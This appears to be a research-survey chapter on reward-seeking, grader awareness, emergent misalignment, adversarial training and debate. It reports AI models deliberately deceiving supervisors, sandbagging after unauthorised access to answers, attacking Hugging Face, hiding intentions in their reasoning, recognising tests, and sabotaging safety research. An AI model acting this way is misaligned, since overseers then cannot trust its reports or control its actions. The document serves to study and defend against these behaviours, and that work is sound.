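As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, a reward-seeker and a model that follows the developer's intention behave identically. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found a way around part of this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They changed what models believed about the grader and measured how much the models' behaviour changed as a result.

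The simplest method is to tell the model in its instructions what the grader rewards, but capable models may not believe this or may recognise it as a test. In one attempt, a model wrote that it would side with users because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training a model a little further on invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat a false claim as true. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on it, so the model cannot just copy the behaviour.

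They started with harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to build a Python list with a loop over several lines or with a compact expression called a comprehension. A model that writes more comprehensions after learning that the grader rewards them might be seeking reward, or it might have inferred that users like comprehensions too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law preferred comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support European law, and switched to comprehensions.

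To rule out this inference, the researchers made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ while another authority $D$, such as the developer, prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. The other copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy's work has the feature, the grader gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive gap means the model's behaviour follows the grader more than the other authority. A model that ignores both has a gap of about zero, even if it often uses comprehensions.

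The researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds, because a rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. They convert each rate $R$ to $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$ before subtracting, so a change from 50% to 73% and one from 90% to 96% both count as about 1.

Each copy learned from roughly 9,200 documents, half about each of two authorities. Across the copies, the authorities were an OpenAI grader, users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The law served as a control because models have little reason to take it into account when they write code.

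### The grader gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from one o3 training run. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of authorities, three features of programming style and both directions of belief. They then gave the copies 14 sets of coding tasks.

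On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint against all three other authorities. The gaps between those other authorities changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to anything they read about authorities. The increase was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on two other sets of tasks, where the gap shrank slightly for some pairs.

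The researchers then tried the method on honesty. In one test, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, but the model needs that tool to finish its coding task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives how often each copy broke its promise:

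| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task finished | Grader wants honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap rises from about 0.7 to about 4.2 in log-odds. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 87% doesn't show that the documents taught it to lie. The large change came in the other copy, which mostly stopped breaking promises once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The late checkpoint could evidently keep a promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it thought would score well.

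In some attempts, the model's written reasoning shows the conflict directly. One copy noted that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that the grader's unit tests would fail if it kept its commitment. It called its plan "explicit deception" and carried it out. The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, so it illustrates the figures but adds little evidence beyond them.

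### Does the measurement work?

A gap in the grader's favour would mean little if the method produced one for every model, so Højmark and colleagues tested it on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They trained one version to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, whose choices leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think their training was too weak to overcome the original model's tendency to favour the grader. That is plausible, but the method itself could also be at fault.

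A better check used two models that other people had trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had used reinforcement learning to produce models that cheated on coding tasks by changing the files containing their tests. The average gap on comprehensions was 86 points for the version based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model, and 15 points for the version based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original. Redwood had already noticed that the gpt-oss-120b version took to reward hacking more strongly than the Kimi version.

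The invented documents never mentioned the exploits that these models had learned, and a narrow habit of editing test files should not make a model respond to whether a grader likes comprehensions. So although reward hacking does not imply reward-seeking, training that rewards hacking can apparently increase reward-seeking.

This result and the o3 run both fit Christiano's prediction. They do not show that any model wants reward for its own sake, because the method measures how much beliefs about the grader matter, not why. A model might satisfy its grader because it values approval, or because it wants to avoid changes to some other aim. The two would behave alike under supervision, but the second would have no reason to keep satisfying graders who could no longer change it.

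The study has further limits. The evidence for an increase during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming problems. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. An authority the study did not measure, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence the models more than the grader does. The invented documents might also be more convincing about one authority than another. That could distort a gap's size, but would not explain why it grew between checkpoints that learned from the same documents.

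A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. Models could often recall an implanted fact when asked but then fail to use it in a task. Little or no gap in a new model could therefore mean either that it is not a reward-seeker or that the documents did not implant the belief firmly enough for the model to act on it. Future models may also notice that someone has implanted a belief.

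### Awareness of graders in newer models

Developers have reported signs of grader awareness in models newer than OpenAI's o3, which dates from 2025, and Højmark and colleagues collect several of these reports. During early training, versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers to suit. Anthropic also monitored the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it works. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the activations showed signs of grader awareness even though neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

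Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents more exploitable training tasks differently from less exploitable ones, and that this difference grew over training. Researchers then changed the model's activations to weaken its representation of the grader, which changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is the kind of intervention that Sober's heart experiment requires, and it shows that the representation contributed to the reward.

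A model may notice that it is being scored without seeking the grader's approval. It may behave as it would have anyway, or even act against the grader's preferences. The intervention on Fable 5 is stronger evidence than the monitor's 5% because it shows that the representation affects what the model does, but it does not show what the model would do if the grader and its developers disagreed.

Some models have gone beyond speculation and cheated. Claude Mythos Preview once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The most serious incident so far was the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company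 that hosts AI models and data, which METR investigated with Redwood. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how their test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

These cases do not show whether newer models seek reward more often, because developers now look harder for such behaviour and more capable models have more ways to cheat. Even for plain reward hacking, Rogero finds that more capable models cheat more in some comparisons and less in another.

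### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Reward hacking can also change how a model behaves where there is nothing to hack. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training in one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to other kinds. According to Rogero's summary of Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), a model that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human ratings removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

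This resembles the experiment with Alice and Bob, in which rewarding one of Alice's habits also spread all her others. Text written by people tends to associate cheating with dishonesty and disregard for rules, so rewarding a model for cheating against its instructions may strengthen a whole character who does such things. The repair may have been incomplete because the human ratings covered mainly conversations and so provided no distinguishing cases for complex tasks.

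The remedy that worked best is called inoculation prompting. During training, developers tell the model that exploiting the scoring is allowed. The model still uses the exploit and earns reward for it, but it is now following instructions, so the reward no longer strengthens a tendency to break rules. Developers can also still see which of their tasks are exploitable.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports both findings with a separate experiment. It reports that misalignment rose when models began to reward hack and did not rise in training runs where they never learned to hack. When the instructions presented hacking as acceptable, models that hacked scored about the same on misalignment as models that did not.

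The researchers also tried to get the same protection without special instructions by using synthetic documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with being well aligned. The model expressed this belief much more often than the original model did, even in a debate or under hostile questioning, and it described its own hacks more favourably. However, the belief did not protect it from emergent misalignment.

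The failure also matters for the Apollo and OpenAI study, because both depend on implanting beliefs with invented documents. Højmark and colleagues observed that models can recall an implanted fact without using it, which suggests one explanation. An instruction is in the model's context when it finds the exploit, but a belief from earlier training may not affect what it does then. If so, the grader gap may understate how much some models' behaviour depends on the grader.

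Rogero notes that nobody understands well why inoculation prompting works, and later research found conditions under which the misbehaviour returned. Anthropic's researchers recommend it only alongside other protections. It also leaves the exploit in place, so a model told that it may cheat can still learn how.

Punishing models for what they write in their reasoning can be worse than doing nothing. Developers can often detect reward hacking by reading this reasoning. But if they also lower the reward when the reasoning reveals hacking, models can learn to hide their intentions and keep hacking. Training then favours reasoning that looks innocent, much as Ofria's test favoured organisms that copied themselves slowly only while he was measuring them.

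### Why a wider range of cases may not help

Moving the coin in a few training levels helped Langosco and colleagues' agent because running to the right then earned it less reward. A reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly never loses reward in this way, however varied the training tasks are, because it does what the grader rewards in all of them. A model with better motives therefore cannot score higher than it.

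Training against a reward-seeker's bad behaviour may therefore teach it only that graders penalise that behaviour in such situations. Højmark and colleagues cite early evidence of this from their previous work, in which training meant to reduce deceptive behaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

They suggest measuring the grader gap repeatedly during training. If it rises suddenly, the grader may have begun to reward something the model does not believe its developers want, and developers could look for the faulty task before cheating becomes common. They would be treating reward-seeking as a symptom of a wrong score, which they know how to correct. But the method has not yet been shown to work as an early warning.

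## Can adversarially chosen tests remove the proxy?

Langosco and colleagues knew which levels would make their agent pursue the coin, but developers usually don't know which cases would expose a proxy. Adversarial training uses an adversary, usually a program, to search for situations where the agent does badly and add them to its training. If a proxy survives only because cases that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare, the adversary can make those cases common.

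### Regret

The adversary needs a measure of how badly the agent is doing. A low score is a poor measure, because in some situations no agent could score well. Regret corrects for this. It is the best return (total reward in one run) that any policy could achieve in a situation, minus the return that the agent's own policy achieves there. For a policy $\pi$ in a situation $\theta$, with return $V$,

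$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Suppose a mouse in a maze earns 1 point for reaching some cheese. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, and the mouse has learned to run there and stay.

| Maze | Best possible return | Mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese somewhere else | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

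An adversary that looks for low returns might choose mazes with walled-off cheese, from which the mouse learns nothing, whereas one that looks for high regret chooses the mazes where the cheese has moved.

Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average return over a fixed mix of situations. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret in its worst situation is as small as possible:

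$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta} G(\pi;\theta).$$

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 maze out of 1,000, and a policy that always runs to the corner loses 1 point in each of those mazes. Its average loss is 0.001. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if it accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best average, it accepts this one. Minimax regret training with the same tolerance rejects the policy because its worst-case regret is 1. It would still reject the policy if the cheese were away from the corner in only one maze out of a million.

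### What the theorem guarantees

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves general versions of both halves of this example. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing cases in training and $\beta$ their share in later use. In each distinguishing case, following the proxy can lose more than $C$, on a scale where returns run from 0 to 1. If $\alpha$ is no larger than the tolerance $\varepsilon$, then some policy that ordinary training would accept follows the proxy perfectly and loses more than $\beta C$ on average in later use. With $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.5$, it loses more than 0.45. The result does not establish how often ordinary training will accept such a policy.

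The result for minimax regret is much stronger. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return, for every mix of situations the adversary could have chosen. This is because a policy that can observe which situation it is in could act optimally in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every situation, and therefore on average over any mix.

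The developers don't have to know what the proxy is. But once the adversary finds cases that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, the developers must be able to train the agent on those cases, and the reward must be correct there.

The agent must also be able to tell situations apart. Suppose the cheese lies behind one of two identical doors, and the mouse can open only one. Choosing at random gives a regret of 0.5 whichever door hides the cheese, and no policy can guarantee less. Minimax regret then gives the mouse no reason to reduce its regret below 0.5 in other situations. It could ignore visible cheese half the time and still count as optimal. The researchers prove a weaker guarantee for such cases and point to a refinement of minimax regret that could restore the incentive.

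### Mice, cheese and keys

The researchers tested the idea in three kinds of maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, so finding the dish was a proxy for finding the cheese. The third was a version of Langosco and colleagues' game with keys and chests. The share of distinguishing mazes ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and the researchers also tried training without any such mazes and with only such mazes.

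They compared ordinary training on random mazes with two adversarial methods. One method saves the mazes with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the saved mazes, such as adding a wall. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one.

Regret is hard to measure because the best possible return is usually unknown. A practical estimate instead uses the best return the agent has achieved in the same maze. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the true best return with a route-finding algorithm, which is possible in a small maze but not in most real tasks.

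With ordinary training, agents in the corner mazes and the key-and-chest mazes kept following the proxy until about 10% of the mazes were distinguishing. In the dish mazes, 1% was enough to stop them from following it. All the adversarial methods produced agents that found the cheese in the corner mazes when 1% were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three kinds of maze whenever the share of distinguishing mazes was above zero.

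Longer training was a poor substitute for choosing tests adversarially. When distinguishing cases were very rare in the dish mazes, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training achieved less than 200 million steps of most adversarial methods.

The researchers also tried adversaries that looked for low returns instead of high regret. The cheese was out of reach in about 80% of the corner mazes that these adversaries saved, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes. The agents then failed to learn even the ordinary mazes.

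These thresholds depend on the details of the experiment. The agent received six copies of the dish's location and only one of the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn. With one copy of each, even ordinary training was fairly robust when cases that distinguished the dish from the cheese were rare. The adversarial methods worked about equally well however many copies there were.

### Where the proxy survived

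An adversary that only saves and repeats mazes must first come across a distinguishing one. As such mazes became rarer, every method except ACCEL with exact regret eventually failed. When there were none at all, every method in the main comparison failed. In a further experiment, the researchers let ACCEL move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. It then found distinguishing mazes and prevented the failure even when the original mazes included none.

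ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the mazes with keys and chests when it had to estimate regret from the agent's own past returns. The distinguishing mazes contain few chests, so an agent seldom opens them quickly by luck. Its best past return is well below what is possible, so ACCEL underestimates its regret. The estimate is least reliable when the agent has never behaved well, because there is no better run to compare its behaviour with.

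When the researchers moved the cheese to every free position in one maze, some of the more successful agents found it nearly everywhere but missed it in a few places. An agent can therefore have a high average across distinguishing cases and still fail in some of them.

### Hillis's parasites

In the 1980s, researchers had no theory of goal misgeneralisation, but they were already letting tests adapt to the systems they scored. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved sorting networks, which are fixed lists of steps that each compare two numbers and swap them if they are in the wrong order. Hillis wanted short networks that could sort any 16 numbers. The shortest known network had 60 steps.

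A network that correctly sorts every sequence of 16 zeros and ones can sort any 16 values, so 65,536 tests check it completely. Hillis scored each network on a random sample of tests to save time. His best network had 65 steps, no better than a design from 1962.

He found two causes. The population got stuck on reasonable solutions that it could not improve without first making them worse. Most of the tests had also become useless, because after a few generations nearly every surviving network passed them. In terms of the Price equation, the variance in fitness had almost disappeared, so selection had little effect.

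Hillis then evolved the tests as well, in a process called coevolution. Each set of 10 to 20 test sequences, which he called a parasite, was scored by how many of them a neighbouring network failed to sort. If many networks had the same flaw, tests that exposed it multiplied, and networks with that flaw scored worse. The best network now had 61 steps, fewer than every published design except the one with 60. Hillis called the results preliminary and reported only the best network from each method, but he wrote that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster.

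In this experiment, no test could be scored wrongly, because a sequence is either in order or not. The parasites only had to find informative cases, which minimax regret training is also designed to do.

### When the tests become too hard

Coevolution can also stop working when the tests improve too quickly. If every solution fails every test, all the solutions score the same and selection cannot favour any of them. Cartlidge and Bullock call this disengagement in *Learning lessons from the common cold* and show it in a deliberately simple game.

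Each of the 25 solutions was a string of 100 zeros and ones, and it scored a point for every one. Each of the 25 parasites had two such strings and scored a point at every position where either string had a one. The higher score won the game. This gave the parasites an advantage, since a random parasite scores about 75 and a random solution about 50. At first both sides improved quickly. In a typical run, the parasites then began to win every game, and for nearly 400 generations both sides drifted back to those random levels.

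Cartlidge and Bullock prevented this by making the parasites less harmful. In nature, a parasite that spreads through contact between its hosts, like the common cold, does better if the hosts stay well enough to move around. Under the new scoring rule, a parasite scored highest when its opponents won a quarter of their games. Both sides stayed in competition and evolved further than before. When they gave the parasites a third string, the original rule led to immediate and permanent disengagement, but every run with the new rule avoided it.

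Regret solves only part of this problem. It rules out impossible tests, but a solvable maze far beyond the agent's present skill still has high regret, and the agent learns nothing from it if every attempt fails. Estimating regret from the agent's own best run avoids such mazes, because any maze the agent has never solved gets a regret of zero. But the same feature misled the adversary in the game with keys and chests, so a developer has to trade one failure against the other.

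### Programs that fight each other

Coevolution has two other common failures. Solutions may exploit the peculiarities of their current opponents, or they may cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each new winner loses to an old strategy that has dropped out. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied both failures with a language model.

One experiment used Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share one computer memory, and each tries to crash the others while staying running itself. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the warriors and proposed changes to them, and selection kept the warriors that were best at surviving and eliminating their rivals.

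Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate Core War program, or warrior, against each of 294 warriors written by people. For 96.3% of the human-written warriors, at least one evolved warrior could win or draw. But a single evolved warrior could do so against only 27.9% of them on average, so success against one opponent was a poor proxy for general skill at Core War.

They then evolved warriors in rounds. In the full version, each new warrior fought all the earlier champions at once. Over 96 runs, champions could beat or draw with a larger share of human warriors, on average, from round to round. This happened even when a new warrior faced only the most recent champion, so a changing opponent was enough to produce some general skill. A longer history mainly reduced circling, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. There were 77% fewer of these groups of three when warriors trained against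 up to ten earlier champions instead of one.

Champions from different runs also became more alike in which opponents they could beat, though the effect was weak. Their code remained as varied as before. Adversarial selection can therefore make programs behave more alike without making their code more alike. This matters if two programs that fight alike would act differently in other settings.

Core War is a favourable case for this kind of training because winning is both what the process rewards and what the researchers wanted. The only mismatch is the limited range of opponents, which more varied opponents could correct. The experiment does not show what adaptive opponents do when the score itself rewards the wrong thing.

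### A simulation of deceptive models

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) examines tests that are sometimes wrong. It simulates populations of AI models without training any neural networks. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for its effect on the model's test score and another for its true value to the world. A belief is deceptive if it raises the score but has negative true value. Models that score well leave more descendants, and true value has no direct effect on reproduction.

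In the simplest version, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two numbers:

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}.$$

When the correlation $\rho$ between test score and true value is 0, a quarter of the beliefs are deceptive before selection, and selection raised that share to about 35% on average. Even when $\rho$ is 0.8, about 10% of beliefs are deceptive before selection. When the correlation was perfect, there were no deceptive beliefs to select.

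Later versions added mutation, which randomly replaces some of a model's beliefs, and a distinct cluster of deceptive beliefs. Under strong selection, mutation raised the average test score from about 0.70 to 0.96. True value did not rise with the test score, and with mutation it was slightly lower under strong selection than under weak selection (−0.083 against −0.058).

Eicher then tried several ways of improving the tests and compared each with an unchanged baseline. Adaptive tests, which add questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs, did not significantly change the models' scores when used alone, and they lowered true value by 0.060. Better evaluators, whose scores gradually became more correlated with true value, reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores by 0.101. Combining adaptive tests, better evaluators and mutation reduced the deceptive share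 by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.122, while test scores stayed about the same.

Better evaluators alone reduced deception significantly, but only the combination did so without lowering test scores, among the options Eicher tried. Eicher also concludes that test scores improved significantly, but the results show a change of −0.006, well within chance.

Eicher treats the lower scores under better evaluators as a drawback, because developers prefer models that score well. This may be less of a drawback than it seems, since scores should fall when an evaluator stops giving credit for deceptive beliefs, just as marks fall when a teacher starts to notice copied homework.

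The simulation also does not show that all three changes are necessary, since Eicher did not test them in pairs. Better evaluators and mutation might work as well without adaptive tests.

The simulation is weak evidence about real training. Its evaluators improve because the program raises the correlation, whereas real developers would have to discover how to do that. Its beliefs have independent effects and mostly fixed values, while changing one behaviour of a neural network often alters others. The selection it models is also closer to developers choosing which model to build on than to gradient descent. The figures for deception are therefore a poor guide to how much deception real models would acquire. The simulation does give a reason to check whether adaptive tests still help when the score is unreliable, which the experiments with mazes, sorting networks and Core War could not show.

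### The adversary needs a correct score

An adversary can find only what the score counts as a failure. GenProg's "repaired" program returned an empty list, which is in order whatever the input, so it had zero regret on every possible test and no adversary choosing the inputs could have exposed it. The same is true of a reward-seeker that always predicts its grader correctly.

Adversarial training can make a wrong score more harmful because it moves training towards unusual situations, where a score that developers designed for ordinary situations is more likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* acknowledges this problem and suggests that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare cases.

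Developers could also ask people to judge the cases that the adversary finds. This focuses human effort on a few revealing cases, but people still have to recognise bad answers. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, is meant to help them do so.

### Cases that the adversary cannot reach

The minimax theorem covers only situations that the adversary can create. The researchers could move the cheese because they wrote the program that generated the mazes. An adversary editing the diary of Shah and colleagues' scheduling assistant would have needed some way to represent a pandemic. Other situations are too dangerous to create. For example, a developer cannot safely test how a system would behave if nobody could switch it off, because the test would require giving up the ability to switch it off.

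The researchers reply that progress in AI should help, because more capable systems can also be more capable adversaries. This seems right for cases that a simulator can represent. It is less reassuring when the adversary and the system learned from similar data, since the adversary may then miss the same things.

### Systems that recognise tests

A system may also learn to tell tests from ordinary use. It need not know what a test is to do this, as with Ofria's digital organisms. To such a system, moved cheese in a test and moved cheese in ordinary use are different situations, and the adversary can create only the first. A policy that pursues the cheese in tests and the corner everywhere else therefore has no regret in any maze the adversary can offer. Eicher argues that testing itself puts models under pressure to appear aligned, because those that fail are less likely to be used as the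 basis for later ones.

Building tests from records of real requests is one way to make them more like ordinary use. But a similar change only partly worked for Ofria, and such records contain no situations that have not happened yet.

Developers can also keep some tests out of training and use them only for checking. Training then cannot teach the system to pass those particular tests, though the system may still recognise them because they resemble other tests.

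Another option is to monitor the system in ordinary use, as Ofria eventually did with his organisms. The system then has no separate test to recognise, although an AI system may still notice the monitoring. But monitoring detects a failure only once it has begun. Ofria could delete an organism that copied itself too fast, whereas a developer may not be able to undo what a deployed system has done.

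## Can a game between players reward the intended trait?

Adversarial tests help only if the score is right, and for some traits nobody can write a correct score. Honesty is one of them, because a grader who cannot tell whether an answer is true will sometimes reward a convincing false one. For such a trait, a designer can instead set up a game in which having the trait is the best way to win.

In the game, the intended behaviour must win at equilibrium, a state where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Training must also lead the players to that equilibrium.

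### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1980 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, invited game theorists to submit programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player's points depend on both choices:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
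| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the opponent does. But if both players defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. Axelrod's matches lasted 200 rounds, so a program could respond to what its opponent had done earlier.

Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won Axelrod's first tournament, which had 14 entries, according to *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021). It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Its success led people to recommend that strategies never defect first, retaliate, forgive, and be predictable enough for others to cooperate with. Tit for tat also won Axelrod's second tournament. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that it also did well in most evolutionary simulations of the game, which usually ended with a population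 of strategies that cooperated with one another.

Tit for tat cannot outscore its opponent in any match, because it defects only after the opponent has. Its total depends on how many opponents will cooperate with it. Two copies of tit for tat earn 600 points each. Against a program that always defects, tit for tat loses by 199 to 204, and two programs that always defect earn only 200 each. If four programs each play one match against every other, the totals are:

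| Programs | Each tit for tat | Each that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Two tit for tat, two that always defect | 998 | 608 |
| One tit for tat, three that always defect | 597 | 604 |

A single change to the field can reverse the result. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reports a similar effect on a larger scale from rerunning the original programs. Tit for tat was still a leading strategy, but it benefited from a field in which the other top programs also tended to reciprocate. Several mid-ranked programs did much better when the field was more varied or noisier. Noise hurts tit for tat because one accidental defection makes two copies take turns defecting, which lowers their average from 3 points a round to 2.5.

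Axelrod's scoring rule gave no separate reward for cooperation, and he scored players individually, whereas Muir scored whole cages. Cooperation scored well because opponents could retaliate against defection. But if everyone else always defects, a lone cooperator only loses points, so permanent defection is also an equilibrium. Players can therefore end up in a different equilibrium even when the game has one with the intended behaviour.

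### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a game meant to reward honesty. Two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from helping the other deceive the judge. The debaters are usually copies of one model that learns by playing against itself. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

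The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters will try to tell the truth in every equilibrium, and self-play training will get close to an equilibrium. These hopes correspond to the two requirements. Irving and colleagues present the claim as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings.

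In one of their examples, a debater claims that there are 26 primes from 1 to 100, when there are really 25. So that the judge does not have to test a hundred numbers, the debater must split the range in two and give a count for each half. The two counts have to add up to 26, so at least one of them is false, and the opponent picks a false one for the debater to split next.

| Range | Debater's counts for the two parts | True counts |
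|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1–50: 15; 51–100: 11 | 15; 10 |
| 51–100 | 51–75: 6; 76–100: 5 | 6; 4 |
| 76–100 | 76–88: 2; 89–100: 3 | 2; 2 |
| 89–100 | 89–94: 2; 95–100: 1 | 1; 1 |
| 89–94 | 89–91: 2; 92–94: 0 | 1; 0 |
| 89–91 | 89–90: 1; 91: 1 | 1; 0 |

The debater now has to claim that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and declares the opponent the winner. The judge has done six additions and one division. For a range of a billion numbers, about 30 splits would be enough. A debater who had said 25 at the start could have given true counts throughout, and the opponent would have found no error to challenge.

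Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to show how much debate could in principle help a judge. They replace the human judge with a program that has limited (polynomial) time. On its own, the program can check any answer that comes with a short proof. By judging debates between perfect players, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that is thought to be much larger and includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns. They describe this as an analogy, since real debaters do not have unlimited computing power and people are not programs.

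Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two agents disagreed about a picture of a handwritten digit. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the pixels the agents revealed. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose misleading pixels but could not invent them. Debate needs some evidence of this kind. As the researchers point out, two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin.

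### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, the opponent always knows which half is false. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found that human debaters often don't know which part of an argument is false. They had people debate physics questions and fixed several weaknesses in the rules. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. Their fix for AI debaters is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement and let the opponent question that copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued.

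"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" reports an unsolved problem with debate. A dishonest debater can build a long argument in which a few steps are false, but neither debater knows which ones. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can say only that each step has a small chance of being the mistake. If one of 1,000 steps is false and the judge checks 50 at random, the judge has a 5% chance of finding it.

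Rejecting all long arguments would not solve the problem, because some true conclusions need them. A dishonest critic can claim that a sound argument must contain an error somewhere, just as an honest critic can about a flawed one. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other does not.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A computer can quickly show that it has prime factors smaller than itself, but finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater can deny that these factors exist by picking a number X and claiming both that no factor is smaller than X and that no factor is larger. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false claim could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano do not expect this trick to work, since a judge could learn that factoring is hard.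 In their physics debates, though, they found no feature that distinguished obfuscated arguments from honest ones.

The complexity result does not rule this out, because its debaters can find any flaw that exists. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a version for debaters with limited computing power, in which the debater arguing for the correct answer always has the higher expected payoff. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. For example, a programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works before anyone raised a doubt.

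### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debates but changes who has to find the flaw. A prover makes a claim and breaks it into subclaims, and an estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks it down further. This continues until a person can judge the remaining question.

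With RSA-2048, the estimator can give both of the dishonest prover's claims a low probability. To exploit this, the prover would have to show that one claim deserves a higher probability, which requires knowing where the factors lie. If neither player can locate the flaw, the estimator wins.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a prover with a correct and suitable argument can win against any estimator. They also prove that an estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using not much more computing power than the prover. The second result is for a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Here the prover commits first, because the proof constructs the estimator for one fixed prover.

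The guarantees also need assumptions about the question. It must break down into parts that people can judge correctly, and the prover must be able to find at least one stable argument. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims have little effect on its conclusion. (The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that led to an error in the main theorem, which a revision of July 2026 corrected.)

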